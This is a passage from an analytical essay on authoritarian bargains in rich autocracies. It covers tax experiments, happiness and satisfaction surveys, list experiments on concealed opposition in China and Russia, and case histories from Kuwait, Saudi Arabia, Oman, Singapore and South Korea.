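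Martin cites research on local governments in Brazil by Fernanda Brollo and colleagues among the studies that link reliance on taxes to better government. Paler credits the same team with the explanation that windfalls let politicians steal more while still satisfying voters who do not know how large the budget is. Suppose a town has a budget of 100 and voters expect services worth 80, so the mayor can take 20. If a transfer from the capital raises the budget to 130 and voters do not hear about it, the mayor can take 50 and provide the same services. Voters could care as much about stolen transfers as about stolen taxes and still not object, because they would not know about the theft. The remedy would be to publish the accounts, and in Blora the spending figures did make people in the windfall group more critical.

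A 1999 reform of how Indonesia shared its resource revenue gave some districts a windfall. *Resource Windfalls and Local Government Behavior* compares these districts with neighbors across provincial borders that did not receive one. The districts with the windfall spent more but did not lower local taxes. On this evidence, resource money does not automatically free citizens from taxation, contrary to what rentier theory assumes. However, Indonesian districts had little control over taxes, so they are a weak guide to what a national government with oil would do.

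Powerful groups can also take windfalls for themselves. In another part of her dissertation, Paler studied aid given to 212 villages in Aceh, Indonesia, after a civil war, mainly for civilian victims. The amount depended on arbitrary cutoffs, so she could compare villages just above a cutoff with similar villages just below it. Former combatants were more likely to capture the money where they were strong and on bad terms with civilians. To her surprise, larger grants did not leave civilians in those villages with fewer benefits or more social tension. This suggests that a powerful group can take a share of a windfall without leaving everyone else worse off.

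### Demands and the power to enforce them

None of the participants in these experiments had lived as many Gulf citizens do. In Blora, 93 percent of the households had paid at least one tax in the previous year, so even the windfall group consisted largely of taxpayers. Martin's teenagers and the residents of Kananga may come closest to people who have never paid tax. Taxation affected the Kananga residents but hardly affected the teenagers, and neither group was rich. The taxes in Blora and Kampala were worth less than half a dollar, and the researchers measured reactions within hours, or within about a day for the postcards. A lifetime of free services and public jobs might change people's expectations of government in ways that a short game cannot reproduce.

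Participants could also complain without much risk. The researchers in Blora, Ghana and Uganda supplied the postcards and petitions, and in Kananga the government hosted the meetings. Saudi citizens may feel just as strongly that the oil is theirs, but the authorities treat dissent as a crime, so that feeling would appear as private resentment, if at all.

Citizens can also feel entitled to public money without having economic leverage, because those who live on oil money have no taxes to withhold. When Paler asked whether people had the power to get the district government to do what they wanted, 78 percent of the windfall group and 76 percent of the tax group said yes. The tax gave people a slightly stronger sense of ownership but no greater sense of power.

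What people demand matters too. Citizens in Martin's experiment could ask only for a larger payment, and taxing them raised the smallest share they would accept from about 41 to 46 percent. If citizens of an oil state came to see the oil as theirs and raised their demands by the same amount, a ruler with rent of 100 per citizen could satisfy them by paying each about 5 more, without giving them any say in government.

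## What residents say and where people move

Tax experiments show how people react to a small payment within hours or days. In surveys, people can assess their whole lives under a government that provides for them but gives them no say, and migration shows where people are willing to live. Rich autocracies look much better in surveys and migration data than in freedom scores.

### How residents rate their lives

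For the World Happiness Report, the polling company Gallup asks people to place their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst life they can imagine for themselves, to 10, the best. Each country's score is a three-year average of residents' answers, according to Khaosod English's *Which country is happiest in Southeast Asia in 2026?* (2026). The scores below are from Happier Lives Institute's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026).

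| Country | Rank | Score (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 21 | 6.821 |
| Saudi Arabia | 22 | 6.817 |
| United States | 23 | 6.816 |
| Uruguay | 31 | 6.635 |
| France | 35 | 6.586 |
| Singapore | 36 | 6.585 |
| Kuwait | 40 | 6.543 |
| Spain | 41 | 6.540 |

Saudi residents rate their lives about as highly as Americans do, although Freedom House gives Saudi Arabia 1 point out of 40 for political rights. Singapore is level with France, and Kuwait with Spain. If living without political voice made life much worse, these countries should score well below the democracies. Their ratings are the strongest evidence that income measures do not rank them too high. They also suggest that consumption-equivalent welfare may underrate Singapore. On that measure, Singapore scored 56.7 in 2007 and France scored 91.5.

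Vietnam, a one-party state that relies on growth, ranked second in Southeast Asia, behind Singapore. It ranked above the Philippines and Indonesia, which hold competitive elections.

By other figures, people in some of these countries seem less happy than their incomes would predict. The Emirates ranks eighth in GDP per person but 21st in happiness, according to Madhyamam's *UAE ranks 21st globally, first in Arab world in 2026 Happiness Report*. Gulf News' *Why the UAE is still the happiest country in Arab world* reports that Bahrain and Oman ranked 55th and 58th for happiness. Singapore is far richer than France, yet its residents rate their lives no higher. A lack of political voice is one possible reason for these gaps, but there are others, such as Singapore's long working hours.

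It is hard to isolate the effect of voice by comparing Uruguay with Kuwait. Suppose, for illustration, that doubling a country's income adds 0.5 to its score. Uruguay has about half of Kuwait's income, so it should score 0.5 lower. It scores 0.09 higher, which leaves about 0.6 to explain. Uruguay's democracy might account for some of that. But El Salvador and Guatemala, which are much poorer than Uruguay and far from model democracies, score 6.578 and 6.533, about the same as Kuwait. Something else that Latin American countries share, such as close families or a habit of giving high ratings, may therefore explain much of the gap.

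Gallup also asks people whether they are satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives. The Emirates ranked fourth in the world on this question, according to Madhyamam, despite a very low score for political rights. The two results are compatible because the question does not mention politics. An engineer who moved to Dubai for a better job may feel freer than before because she can choose among employers and afford to travel. Answers like hers suggest that people can feel in control of their own lives without any control over the government.

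Like the welfare indices, the published ranking averages nationals and migrants together, which matters most in the Emirates. In a state where nationals are 15 percent of residents and the average score is 6.82, migrants would average 6.6 if nationals averaged 8, and 7.1 if nationals averaged only 5. The same overall average could therefore describe a state whose citizens are very contented or quite unhappy. The problem is smaller for Saudi Arabia, where citizens are a majority.

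People also choose their own standard for the best possible life. A Saudi who has never voted may not think of elections when she imagines the top of the ladder. Some philosophers would say that she has adapted to a loss that her rating doesn't reflect. But if the test is how good people's lives seem to them, her rating of 8 counts as much as anyone else's. Like annual income, though, it doesn't show whether her benefits are secure.

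### What migration reveals

Millions of people have moved to the Gulf for work, and Beblawi thought that most of them lived far better there than at home. Suppose a worker earns 5,000 a year at home and could earn 20,000 in the Gulf. If he goes and later renews his contract, he probably prefers the higher wage despite the separation from his family and the limits on his rights. His choice is more reliable than a survey answer because he has to live with the consequences. It is less reliable if a recruiter lied to him or he can't afford to leave.

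His choice is weak evidence about comfortable powerlessness, however, because he gets a wage and a temporary permit, while citizens get the transfers and public jobs. He may also expect to return to a country where he can vote. He values the extra 15,000 more than what he gives up for a few years, but he might still refuse a citizen's income if it meant never having a say.

Citizens have a financial reason not to share citizenship. In the invented state with 15 nationals who each receive 200,000, admitting five more would cut each share to 150,000 if all the money came from rent. In Qatar, too, each new citizen adds to the number of people who can claim state benefits. Shockley and Gengler ran survey experiments there for *Sharing citizenship* and found that Qataris were willing to share citizenship with a narrow ethnic in-group, and that an applicant's individual economic and cultural traits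 mattered less.

Singapore provides a somewhat better test because it naturalizes some immigrants and does not let adult citizens keep a second nationality. Someone who gives up a passport from a full democracy to become Singaporean accepts a weaker vote for life. But she may do it for a spouse, a subsidized apartment or a safe neighborhood, and people who do not apply may just want their sons to avoid military service. The people who move to Singapore are also those most likely to enjoy living there.

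Low emigration from the Gulf states would not show that their citizens would reject an elected parliament at home. A Qatari who moved to France would lose his public job and the company of his relatives, and he could not vote in national elections until he became a citizen, which normally takes years. Staying would therefore show only that he prefers his whole life in Qatar to life as a foreigner elsewhere.

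### Chinese satisfaction with government

China has better long-term data on what people think of their government, although such data is harder to collect there than in a democracy. The authorities scrutinize opinion polls heavily and bar foreign firms from conducting them directly, according to the Harvard Gazette. For *Understanding CCP Resilience* (2020), Cunningham, Saich and Turiel worked with a Chinese polling firm that interviewed more than 31,000 people face to face in eight rounds between 2003 and 2016. The table gives the percentage who were fairly or very satisfied with each level of government.

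| Level of government | 2003 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Central | 86.1 | 93.1 |
| Provincial | 75.0 | 81.7 |
| County | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| Township | 43.6 | 70.2 |

Cunningham and colleagues attribute much of the increase to better living conditions and services. Between 2005 and 2011, for example, the share of villagers with basic medical insurance rose from 32 to 82.8 percent. Satisfaction grew most among poorer people and in inland regions, which the government had targeted with new social programs. Those differences largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for local social spending, roads and the income gap between town and country. One would expect this pattern if the government had earned performance legitimacy.

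The pattern is also difficult to explain by fear alone. In 2003 more than half of those interviewed said they were dissatisfied with their township government, so people were evidently willing to complain about some officials to an interviewer. But criticizing the township may be much safer than criticizing the central government. Some of the movement in satisfaction may also be noise, since satisfaction with townships rose from 54.8 to 70.2 percent between 2015 and 2016, a large rise for one year.

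The survey leaves out some of the people most likely to have complaints. In *Long-term survey reveals Chinese satisfaction* (2020), Turiel said that interior provinces were especially hard to represent and that it did not include migrants. Rural people who move to Chinese cities often have less access to local services than registered residents, so including them might have lowered the satisfaction figures.

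People can also be satisfied with a government's work without consenting to its monopoly on power. A resident of Chicago can be very satisfied with her mayor and still object if the mayor cancels the next election. The questions measured how well people thought each level of government performed, so someone who wished they could vote could still give the highest rating.

### How a list experiment works

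Preference falsification is a particular problem in surveys in China because people who criticize the central government cannot be sure who will read their answers. Researchers use list experiments to let people answer without revealing their own views. Suppose a computer randomly divides 1,000 participants into two groups of 500.

1. The first group sees a list of four harmless items, such as neighbors, colleagues, drug users and the police. Each person reports how many of them they trust, but not which ones. The average is 1.9.
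2. The second group sees the same four items plus the central government. The average is 2.6.
3. Because chance alone decided who saw which list, the two groups should trust the four shared items equally. The extra 0.7 must come from the central government, which implies that 70 percent of people trust it.
4. If 90 percent say they trust it when asked directly, the estimate of preference falsification is 90 − 70 = 20 percentage points.

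A person in the second group can answer "two" without revealing their view of the central government. Answering "zero" or "five" would reveal it, so researchers choose lists that few people would accept or reject entirely. Hardly anyone trusts drug users, for instance, so a count of five is unlikely.

This privacy makes the estimate less precise. If individual counts typically differ from the average by about 0.9, the estimate of 70 percent has a margin of error of about plus or minus 11 points, compared with about 2 points for the direct question put to all 1,000 people. A list experiment may therefore need thousands of participants to detect a modest amount of falsification.

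### Concealed opposition in China

Nicholson and Huang (2023), in *Making the List*, used almost the same list in an online survey of 1,602 people in spring 2018. Asked directly, 90.4 percent said they trusted the central government. The list experiment estimate was 76.7 percent, but its margin of error ran from 56 to 97 percent, so the data are consistent with no falsification. For local government, the two figures were 72.3 and 67.0 percent.

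The evidence was clearer on a question closer to political voice. China had just removed its presidential term limit, allowing a president to stay in power indefinitely. Among people who didn't give a neutral answer, 59.6 percent said they supported the change, but the list estimate was 37.0 percent, with an upper limit of 56.5 percent. Many people who trust the government therefore seem to have had private doubts about the change.

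Other teams have also used list experiments. Nicholson and Huang cite a face-to-face survey by Tang and online surveys by Li, Shi and Zhu and by Robinson and Tannenberg. Carter, Carter and Schick found that about 95 percent of people supported President Xi Jinping when asked directly, but only 65 to 70 percent did in a list experiment (reviewed in Truex 2025, *What We Know About Public Opinion in China*).

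| Researchers | Asked about | Estimated overstatement (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Tang | Central government | 4 |
| Nicholson and Huang | Local government | 5 |
| Nicholson and Huang | Central government | 14 |
| Nicholson and Huang | Removal of the term limit | 23 |
| Robinson and Tannenberg | Central government | 25 |
| Carter, Carter and Schick | Xi Jinping | 25–30 |
| Li, Shi and Zhu | National leaders | 28 |

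Tang's figure is much lower than the others for the central government and its leaders, and his was the only one of these list experiments on trust to use a nationally representative sample. He also collected his data in 2012 and 2013, before most of Xi's rule. The difference may arise because people have become more afraid since then, or because people who answer surveys online differ from the rest of the country. Truex notes that online samples contain too many young, urban and educated people, and that some participants rush through surveys for the payment. A majority supports the leadership in every estimate, and Truex concludes that support is broad but not nearly unanimous.

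Nicholson and Huang found that people with high incomes overstated their trust in both central and local government, while people with low incomes did not. They suggest this is because well-off people have more to lose from punishment. If so, an authoritarian bargain makes approval ratings less reliable as it makes people richer. Overstated trust among the rich also makes the link between income and approval look stronger than it is. Suppose that 70 percent of rich people and 70 percent of poor people truly trust the government, but another 20 percent of the rich pretend to. A direct survey would find 90 percent trust among the rich and 70 percent among the poor, and researchers might wrongly conclude that prosperity caused the difference.

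### Counting errors and other objections

People may report too few items because a longer list is harder to count. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues checked for this in Russia in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (2023). Their first experiments, in 2015, had suggested that President Vladimir Putin's support was mostly sincere. People said they supported an average of 1.11 politicians on a list without him and 1.92 on a list with him. The difference implies that 81 percent supported him, compared with 86 percent who said they did when asked directly.

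By 2021 the gap had grown to more than 20 points. Frye and colleagues therefore ran placebo experiments using figures Russians could safely support or reject, such as the Cuban leader Fidel Castro, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and Pavel Grudinin, a Communist Party presidential candidate.

| Figure | Direct question | List experiment | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, June 2021 | 69% | 46–48% | 21–23 |
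| Castro, March 2021 | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| Grudinin, June 2021 | 30% | 18% | 12 |

The list format itself apparently lowered the estimates, since it also reduced measured support for three placebo figures, including Castro, whom few Russians can have been afraid to say they disliked. Relative to stated support, the drop for Putin was slightly smaller than the drop for the placebo figures. Frye and colleagues think it more likely than not that Putin was about as popular as the polls suggested, though they cannot rule out some falsification.

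The same error could explain part or all of the Chinese results. In 2015 the list format cut Castro's support by about 15 percent of its stated level. An error of that size would reduce Xi's 95 percent to about 81, leaving 11 to 16 points of real concealment. In 2021 the format cut Castro's support by almost 40 percent, and an error of that size would more than explain the gap. But Russian error rates may not apply to China, and counting errors do not easily explain why people overstated support for removing the term limit so much more than trust in the government. That difference suggests at least some of the concealment is real, though Nicholson and Huang used different lists for the two questions and their margins of error are wide.

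In *Support for government in China*, Hickel argues that list experiments may introduce more error than they remove, and prefers implicit association tests. These measure how quickly people pair words for the government with pleasant or unpleasant words, on the assumption that a split-second reaction is hard to fake. *In Government We Trust*, by Huang, Intawan and Nicholson, used such a test and found that the Chinese public implicitly trusts the government.

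However, Huang and colleagues also found that implicit trust was unrelated to the trust people reported, which suggests that the two tests measured different attitudes. City dwellers and educated people had more implicit trust than others but reported less. A fast, favorable reaction may come from years of schooling and propaganda, or from a habit of caution, and it does not show that a person would choose this government over another.

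List estimates can also overstate support, because someone who suspects that the authorities monitor an online survey may not trust the list format either. Truex also estimates that roughly 10 percent of Chinese citizens do not feel comfortable answering questions about the regime. Refusals are more common among rural people, women and those with less education, so surveys may miss some discontent among people who have benefited least from the economy.

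### Approval of rulers and satisfaction with life

People who exaggerate their approval of a government do not necessarily exaggerate how good their lives are. A Chinese clerk who criticizes Xi Jinping may fear for her job, but she risks little by telling a pollster that she is lonely or bored at work. If a quarter of people hide their opposition to the government, that does not mean ladder scores are a quarter too high.

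Nicholson and Huang found that people who reported high life satisfaction were more likely to overstate their trust in local government. One explanation is that some people give cheerful answers to every question, in which case their reported life satisfaction would be inflated too. Another is that contented people have more to lose. The results for income favor the second explanation, since income depends less on mood than a satisfaction rating does. But governments can make happiness a political subject. The Emirates appointed a minister of state for happiness in 2016, and a resident who remembers this may hesitate to report low satisfaction to a stranger.

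Even real contentment with life does not prove approval of the rulers, since a man can rate his life highly because he has healthy children and a good salary and still want a different government. Truex reports a study by Jee and Zhang in which about 42 percent of Chinese respondents opposed the present authoritarian system. About half of that group also rejected multi-party democracy, so only about a fifth of all respondents opposed the system and were open to that alternative.

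Jee and Zhang found that many critics who rejected democracy owed their status to the party-state and worried about losing it. They might welcome more influence for themselves but fear how poorer people would vote. Political voice could therefore have a high value for one citizen and a negative value for another, which is a problem for any welfare index that gives it the same value for everyone.

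### What Qataris would trade

Most Gulf citizens will say yes if researchers ask whether they want to keep a benefit. *Refinancing the Rentier State* describes two experiments that instead made Qataris choose between competing subsidies and types of public spending. Their choices gave a clear and reliable ranking of what they most wanted to keep.

Such a ranking can correct estimates of income. Suppose a government spends 10 per citizen on cheap electricity and 10 on health care, and citizens would rather lose the electricity subsidy than even half of the health spending. An index that values each benefit at its cost counts both as 10, although the subsidy is worth less than half as much to citizens as the health care. Cutting the subsidy would save the ruler 10 per citizen and reduce welfare less than saving the same amount through proportional cuts to everything.

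Citizens' satisfaction may depend on how a rentier state distributes benefits as well as on how much they receive. Some benefits reach every citizen, while others go mostly to people close to the ruling family. *What Money Can't Buy* (Mitchell and Gengler, 2018) studies how perceived inequality in this distribution affects citizens' satisfaction. If a citizen who receives 50 is less satisfied when she believes a better-connected neighbor receives 80, judging by her income alone will overstate how well the bargain is working for her.

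These studies also give a reason to rely on people's choices rather than their answers to direct questions. In Shockley and Gengler's work on citizenship, Qataris' direct answers conflicted with the preferences the experiments revealed, because people gave answers they thought sounded acceptable. So misleading answers are not limited to questions about rulers.

The experiments on spending compare one benefit with another, so they can't show how much income people would give up for a political voice. Researchers could test this by offering a choice between, for example, 10,000 a month under an appointed council and 8,000 under an elected parliament that can dismiss ministers, then varying the second amount until people are evenly divided. If that happened at 9,500, voice would be worth about 5 percent of income to the typical citizen, far less than the 20 percent needed to put South Korea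 above Singapore in 2007. The true value would be higher if some people avoided choosing the parliament out of caution.

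## Case histories of bargains kept, repriced and broken

Surveys record what people think of a bargain at one moment, but rulers can change its terms later. Case histories show who changes them and what citizens can do about it. A case can show that a mechanism exists, such as a ruler restoring a bonus after people complain, but not how often it operates, because writers tend to choose cases in which something memorable happened. For example, they have paid attention to Kuwait because its emir broke with the past, but not to Qatar's decades of calm.

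### Kuwait's parliament

Kuwait had the strongest elected parliament in the Gulf. Members of its National Assembly could question ministers, block laws and reject the emir's choice of crown prince. Emirs had suspended the assembly twice before, from 1976 to 1981 and from 1986 to 1992 (Arab Center Washington DC, *The Supremacy of Executive Power in Kuwait*). Each time, former members and civic groups campaigned for its return. The second restoration came only after Iraq invaded, the ruling family met prominent Kuwaitis in exile, and the United States pressured the emir.

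Emir Mishal al-Ahmad Al-Sabah, who took power in December 2023, had some reason to complain about Kuwait's assembly. The country held ten elections in the 18 years after 2006, and only one assembly served a full term. Members fought constantly with the governments that the emirs appointed, and these disputes delayed a new refinery and an updated debt law. The emir dissolved the assembly in February 2024, but voters returned many of the same members in April.

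On May 10, 2024, Kuwait's emir dissolved the new assembly too, before it had met, and suspended seven articles of the constitution for up to four years. One gave the assembly a share in making laws, another required elections within two months of a dissolution, and a third prohibited suspending the constitution. International IDEA's *Kuwait's Emir dissolves parliament and suspends part of the Constitution* (2024) points out that this left no clear way to bring the assembly back.

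Few Kuwaitis protested the decree suspending the assembly, but that is weak evidence that they agreed with it, since pressure to restore the assembly took several years to build after earlier suspensions. The day after the decree, DW's *Kuwait* (2024) described the country as one of the wealthiest in the world per person. The decree had not made Kuwait poorer, so an income measure would have shown no change.

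### How many Kuwaitis lost their citizenship

In March 2024 Kuwait's government began to take citizenship away from people it accused of fraud or of holding a second nationality. It started with 11 people, and the numbers rose quickly from October, five months after the emir had suspended parliament. By mid-April 2026 a media tracker cited in New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate* had counted 71,059 cases, or 4.6 percent of the country's citizens. The tracker counts decrees in the official gazette, so it misses many wives, children and grandchildren whose nationality depended on a named person. An anonymous Kuwaiti academic told the magazine that the total with dependents might be 250,000 to 300,000, which at the upper end would be almost one citizen in five.

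Official figures are lower and out of date. The interior minister put the number close to 50,000 in August 2025, and the government stopped announcing figures regularly the next month, according to bne IntelliNews' *Kuwait citizenship purge tops 50,000 as new decree tightens revocation rules* (2026).

Kuwait's government paused its announcements of citizenship revocations when the war on Iran began in February 2026 and resumed them within days of the April ceasefire. In June it revoked the citizenship of another 2,192 people, according to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown* (2026). A July 28 decree named six more, five of them activists in exile, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Authorities continue to use nationality as a political weapon against dissidents* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Kuwait strips 415 more of citizenship as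 crackdown continues* (2026) reported at least 415 more revocations in October and cited Gulf media reports that the billionaire Mahmoud Haidar was among those affected. These batches bring the tracker's count to at least 73,600, not including dependents.

### The legal basis

Kuwait's 1959 nationality law distinguishes citizens by origin, whose families settled there before 1920, from naturalized citizens. It allows the government to withdraw citizenship for fraud, unauthorized dual nationality or acts against the state's "supreme interests".

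However, New Lines Magazine found that most of the people affected had obtained their citizenship legally. The largest group was foreign women who had given up their original nationality to take that of their Kuwaiti husbands. The tracker counted 31,703 of them in the two months from December 2024 to February 2025. The government also targeted people whom earlier governments had naturalized for exceptional service, including a famous singer and a well-known actor. When an interviewer asked why, the interior minister gave no legal reason and said artists had already been paid for their work.

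Reem Alsalem, the UN special rapporteur on violence against women, visited Kuwait in September 2025. In *Visit to Kuwait* (2026), she objects that the government applied new rules retroactively and punished whole families. She reports that a 2026 decree took citizenship from 2,176 adult children of Kuwaiti mothers, most of whom had lived in Kuwait all their lives.

People have little chance of reversing such a decision. In spring 2026 the emir amended the nationality law by decree and classified nationality decisions as sovereign acts, which the courts cannot review. The government has a grievance committee, but Alsalem doubts its independence. In August another decree barred naturalized citizens from voting. They could previously vote after 30 years, according to Khaleej Times' *Kuwait amends nationality law; naturalised citizens no longer eligible to vote* (2026). The ban has no effect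 while there is no assembly to elect, but it will exclude them if the assembly returns.

### What people lost

Kuwait's government and its critics disagree about what happens to people stripped of citizenship. A Kuwaiti delegation told a UN committee in August 2026 that these people and their families could keep working, studying and receiving pensions, according to UN Geneva's *Experts of the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination Note Kuwait’s* (2026). Three rights groups say in a briefing, summarized in the Global Statelessness Fund's *Citizenship stripping in Kuwait*, that thousands have become stateless and lost health care, education, jobs, property rights and pensions.

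Both accounts are probably true of some people. Alsalem found that the government had only sporadically granted affected women special residence status and limited civil rights. The interior minister said that women who had been citizens by marriage would recover their privileges only if their "security file is clean". One mother told New Lines Magazine that she had lived on a state allowance for widows and housewives, and that without citizenship she might be unable to pay her rent. Even if the government restores her allowance, it will be a favor that depends on her good behavior.

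An income measure would miss most of this. Someone who loses citizenship but stays in Kuwait still counts as a resident, so GDP per person doesn't change. Public spending per citizen would even rise, by almost 5 percent if the same money went to 71,059 fewer citizens and by about 24 percent if it went to 300,000 fewer.

The yearly risk of losing Kuwaiti citizenship has averaged roughly 2 percent. At a discount rate of 2 percent, a permanent risk of that size would halve the value of a citizen's future benefits. But hardly anyone faces the average risk, since it was far higher for women who became citizens by marriage and has been much lower for most citizens by origin. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026) reports that several citizens by origin have also lost their nationality. When New Lines Magazine asked a young man whose family had broken no rules whether he could wake up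 the next day and no longer be Kuwaiti, he said yes.

Kuwait's campaign to revoke citizenship can also harm people who keep theirs. New Zealand suspended visa-free entry for Kuwaiti passport holders for three months from November 12, 2026, because of uncertainty over the revocations, according to Legit.ng's *New Zealand Announces Visa-Free Entry Suspension for Citizens of 1 Country*.

### Why the emir did it

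bne IntelliNews suggests that Kuwait is short of money and wants fewer people to share it. The war has made this more plausible, because Iran cut off Kuwait's oil exports through the Strait of Hormuz and struck its oil facilities. But the campaign began two years before the war. The government would also save little if it kept paying pensions and salaries, as its delegation says it does.

Politics explains the timing better. The emir raised the citizenship issue in his first speech to the assembly, and in March 2025 he prayed for help in returning Kuwait to its native people. Bedouins, who make up most naturalized Kuwaitis, had become the main group in the parliamentary opposition. In the 1960s and 1970s, a member of the ruling family had reclassified many Bedouins as citizens by origin to win their votes, so citizenship was a political reward long before this emir began revoking it. But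 politics doesn't explain why so many wives lost their citizenship, and one young Bedouin told the magazine that the campaign was not aimed at his community.

The strongest kind of evidence about revocable benefits is a ruler withdrawing them while he can still afford to pay, and Kuwait comes close to this. Whether an elected assembly would have prevented the withdrawal is less clear. Earlier governments had stripped opponents of citizenship while the assembly was sitting, and in 2016 some members tried and failed to give the courts control over revocations. Still, the government never revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people while an assembly could question the interior minister.

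### Saudi handouts and austerity

Saudi Arabia has no elected national parliament, and its rulers have both raised and cut the benefits they give citizens. In February and March 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, King Abdullah announced about $130 billion of spending over several years, equal to around a fifth of the country's annual GDP, or about $7,000 for each Saudi citizen. The package included 500,000 homes, a minimum public-sector wage of 3,000 riyals ($800) a month, a bonus of two months' salary for state employees, and a new unemployment benefit. It also funded 60,000 jobs in the interior ministry, which runs the police, so some of the money went to repression as well as to winning goodwill. The government banned demonstrations, and police filled the streets of Riyadh on the day activists had chosen for a mass protest. Few people came, although protests continued among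 the Shia minority in the east.

The price of oil collapsed in 2014. By 2015 the government had a deficit of about $98 billion, and it then began to take money back.

| Date | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Raised gasoline prices by 50 to 67 percent and increased water and electricity charges | The king dismissed the water minister in April 2016, after complaints about bills |
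| September 2016 | Canceled bonuses and allowances for state employees | The king restored them in April 2017 |
| January 2018 | Introduced a 5 percent value-added tax and raised gasoline prices by 83 to 127 percent | Within a week, the king granted state employees an extra 1,000 riyals ($267) a month |
| May 2020 | Announced a 15 percent value-added tax and an end to the monthly 1,000 riyals | The tax was still 15 percent five years later |

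The first three reversals show that Saudis had some influence without a vote. They complained on social media, and in the spring of 2017 anonymous accounts called for demonstrations over jobs and pay. Officials said they had restored the allowances because the budget had improved, but the calls for protest may have mattered too. The king could calm people by conceding quickly, without giving them any right to be consulted next time.

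In 2020 he conceded much less. Suppose a state employee earned 10,000 riyals a month plus the extra 1,000, and spent it all on taxed goods. She could buy goods with a pre-tax price of 10,476 riyals before the change and 8,696 after it, a loss of 17 percent. Actual losses were usually smaller, because the tax doesn't apply to everything. People grumbled, but there were no large protests. The pandemic may have made the cuts seem necessary, and it kept people at home. The authorities had also arrested clerics, economists and activists since 2017, so many people had reason to keep quiet.

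The government had meanwhile reopened cinemas, allowed concerts and let women drive from 2018. These non-monetary benefits were policy concessions of the kind in Desai and colleagues' model. They made life better for many young Saudis, but the government granted them by decree and jailed several of the women who had campaigned for the right to drive.

GDP would have been a poor guide to these changes. It counts oil revenue whether the king keeps it or hands it out, so in 2011 it mostly reflected the high price of oil. It fell in 2020 because of the pandemic and cheap oil, but the tax increase itself only moved income from households to the government. Measures based on consumption are better guides. Measured Saudi welfare rose quickly between 2007 and 2014, but that comparison ends just before the cuts began.

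### Oman's income tax

Oman may provide a test of whether taxing Gulf citizens leads them to demand a say in government. In June 2025 Sultan Haitham issued a law introducing the first personal income tax in any of the six Gulf monarchies. From January 2028, people will pay 5 percent on annual income above 42,000 rials, about $109,000.

The government expects only about 1 percent of the population to pay. Someone who earns 50,000 rials will owe 5 percent of 8,000, or 400 rials, less than 1 percent of their income. Many of those who pay will be foreign professionals, who couldn't expect to vote in Oman. If Oman stays calm in 2028, that will therefore be weak evidence of how citizens would react to a tax that most of them had to pay.

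Wealthy taxpayers can also leave for Dubai, which is a few hours away by road and has no income tax. If Bates and Lien are right, the sultan may therefore consult this group more than others, perhaps about business rules. That would give them influence over policy without giving ordinary Omanis any.

Researchers could learn more by comparing people who earn just over 42,000 rials with people who earn just under it. Those just over the line will pay almost nothing but will have to deal with the tax authority. If they began asking more questions about the budget, that would suggest the attempt to collect a tax matters more than the amount paid, as it seemed to in Kananga.

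Omanis have already protested without an income tax. In 2011 they demonstrated over jobs and corruption, and Sultan Qaboos responded by promising 50,000 jobs, dismissing ministers and giving the elected council limited legislative powers. They demonstrated again in May 2021, a month after the government introduced a 5 percent value-added tax. They mainly wanted work, and Sultan Haitham ordered the government to create up to 32,000 jobs. The new tax may have added to their anger, but many had been looking for work long before it. The income tax will barely affect GDP per person when it takes effect, since it only moves money from high earners to the government.

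### Singapore

The People's Action Party (PAP) has governed Singapore since 1959. GDP per person rose from about $500 at independence in 1965 to more than $80,000. About four in five residents live in government-built flats, which most of these households own on long leases. No oil state has kept its side of a bargain so well for so long, and Singapore has done it without natural resources.

The party's defenders argue that Singaporeans have a political voice and have repeatedly used it to choose this government. Voting is secret and compulsory, and even critics generally accept that officials count the votes honestly. Opposition parties win seats when they persuade enough people, and the largest of them, the Workers' Party, has held one multi-seat constituency since 2011. The defenders say the government can plan decades ahead because it expects voters to judge it by results, and that it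 has stayed in power because the results have been good. In their view, voters are not powerless just because they keep re-electing a government that serves them well. They add that a small, ethnically mixed country with no resources could not withstand the kind of deadlock that paralyzed Kuwait.

Singapore's economy grew by more than 14 percent in 2010, but income growth did not reveal how dissatisfied voters were. In the 2011 election, angry about expensive housing, crowded trains and high immigration, they gave the ruling People's Action Party (PAP) 60.1 percent of the vote, its lowest share since independence. The government then built many more flats, tightened limits on foreign workers and cut ministers' pay by about a third. The PAP's share rose to 69.9 percent in 2015. Unlike the Saudi king, the government had elections, which gave it a regular and safe way to find out what people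 disliked and a strong reason to act on it.

Elections in Singapore constrain the government's policies more than its hold on power. Most members of parliament run in teams of four or five, and the team with the most votes wins every seat in its constituency. Each team must include a minority candidate, which guarantees seats for ethnic minorities, but the system also makes it harder for small parties to win. A committee of officials, appointed by the prime minister, redraws the constituencies, sometimes only weeks before an election. The campaign lasts nine days. Leaders of the People's Action Party (PAP) have won large defamation judgments against opponents, and ministers can order people to correct online statements that the government considers false.

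In the May 2025 election, the PAP won 65.6 percent of the vote, up from 61.2 percent in 2020, and 87 of 97 seats. The Workers' Party won the other ten. It received about half the votes in the constituencies it contested, but it contested only 26 seats, and no other opposition party contested more. The PAP would therefore have kept its majority even if the Workers' Party had won all 26. Defenders would reply that nobody prevented the opposition from fielding more candidates. Critics would answer that decades of lawsuits and disadvantages have discouraged capable people from joining it.

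Both explanations may be partly right, and the votes alone can't separate them. The votes do show that many Singaporeans want an opposition in parliament but not a new government. The PAP has never lost an election, so nobody knows whether it would give up power if it did. Nor does anyone know whether it would remain as generous if the economy no longer needed citizens' skills.

### South Korea in 1987

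South Korea's military rulers also kept their promise of growth, but citizens still forced them to give up much of their power. The economy grew by more than 10 percent a year in 1986, 1987 and 1988. Judged by income alone, the country would have looked like one of the world's greatest successes, with no sign of trouble.

The crisis began in January 1987, when police tortured a student, Park Jong-chul, to death and tried to hide the cause. In April President Chun Doo-hwan ended talks on direct presidential elections. On June 10 his party nominated Roh Tae-woo, a former general, to succeed him, and protests broke out across the country. Students had demonstrated for years, but now office workers joined them on their lunch breaks, and shopkeepers brought them food and water. On June 26 more than a million people marched, by the organizers' count. Three days later Roh accepted direct elections.

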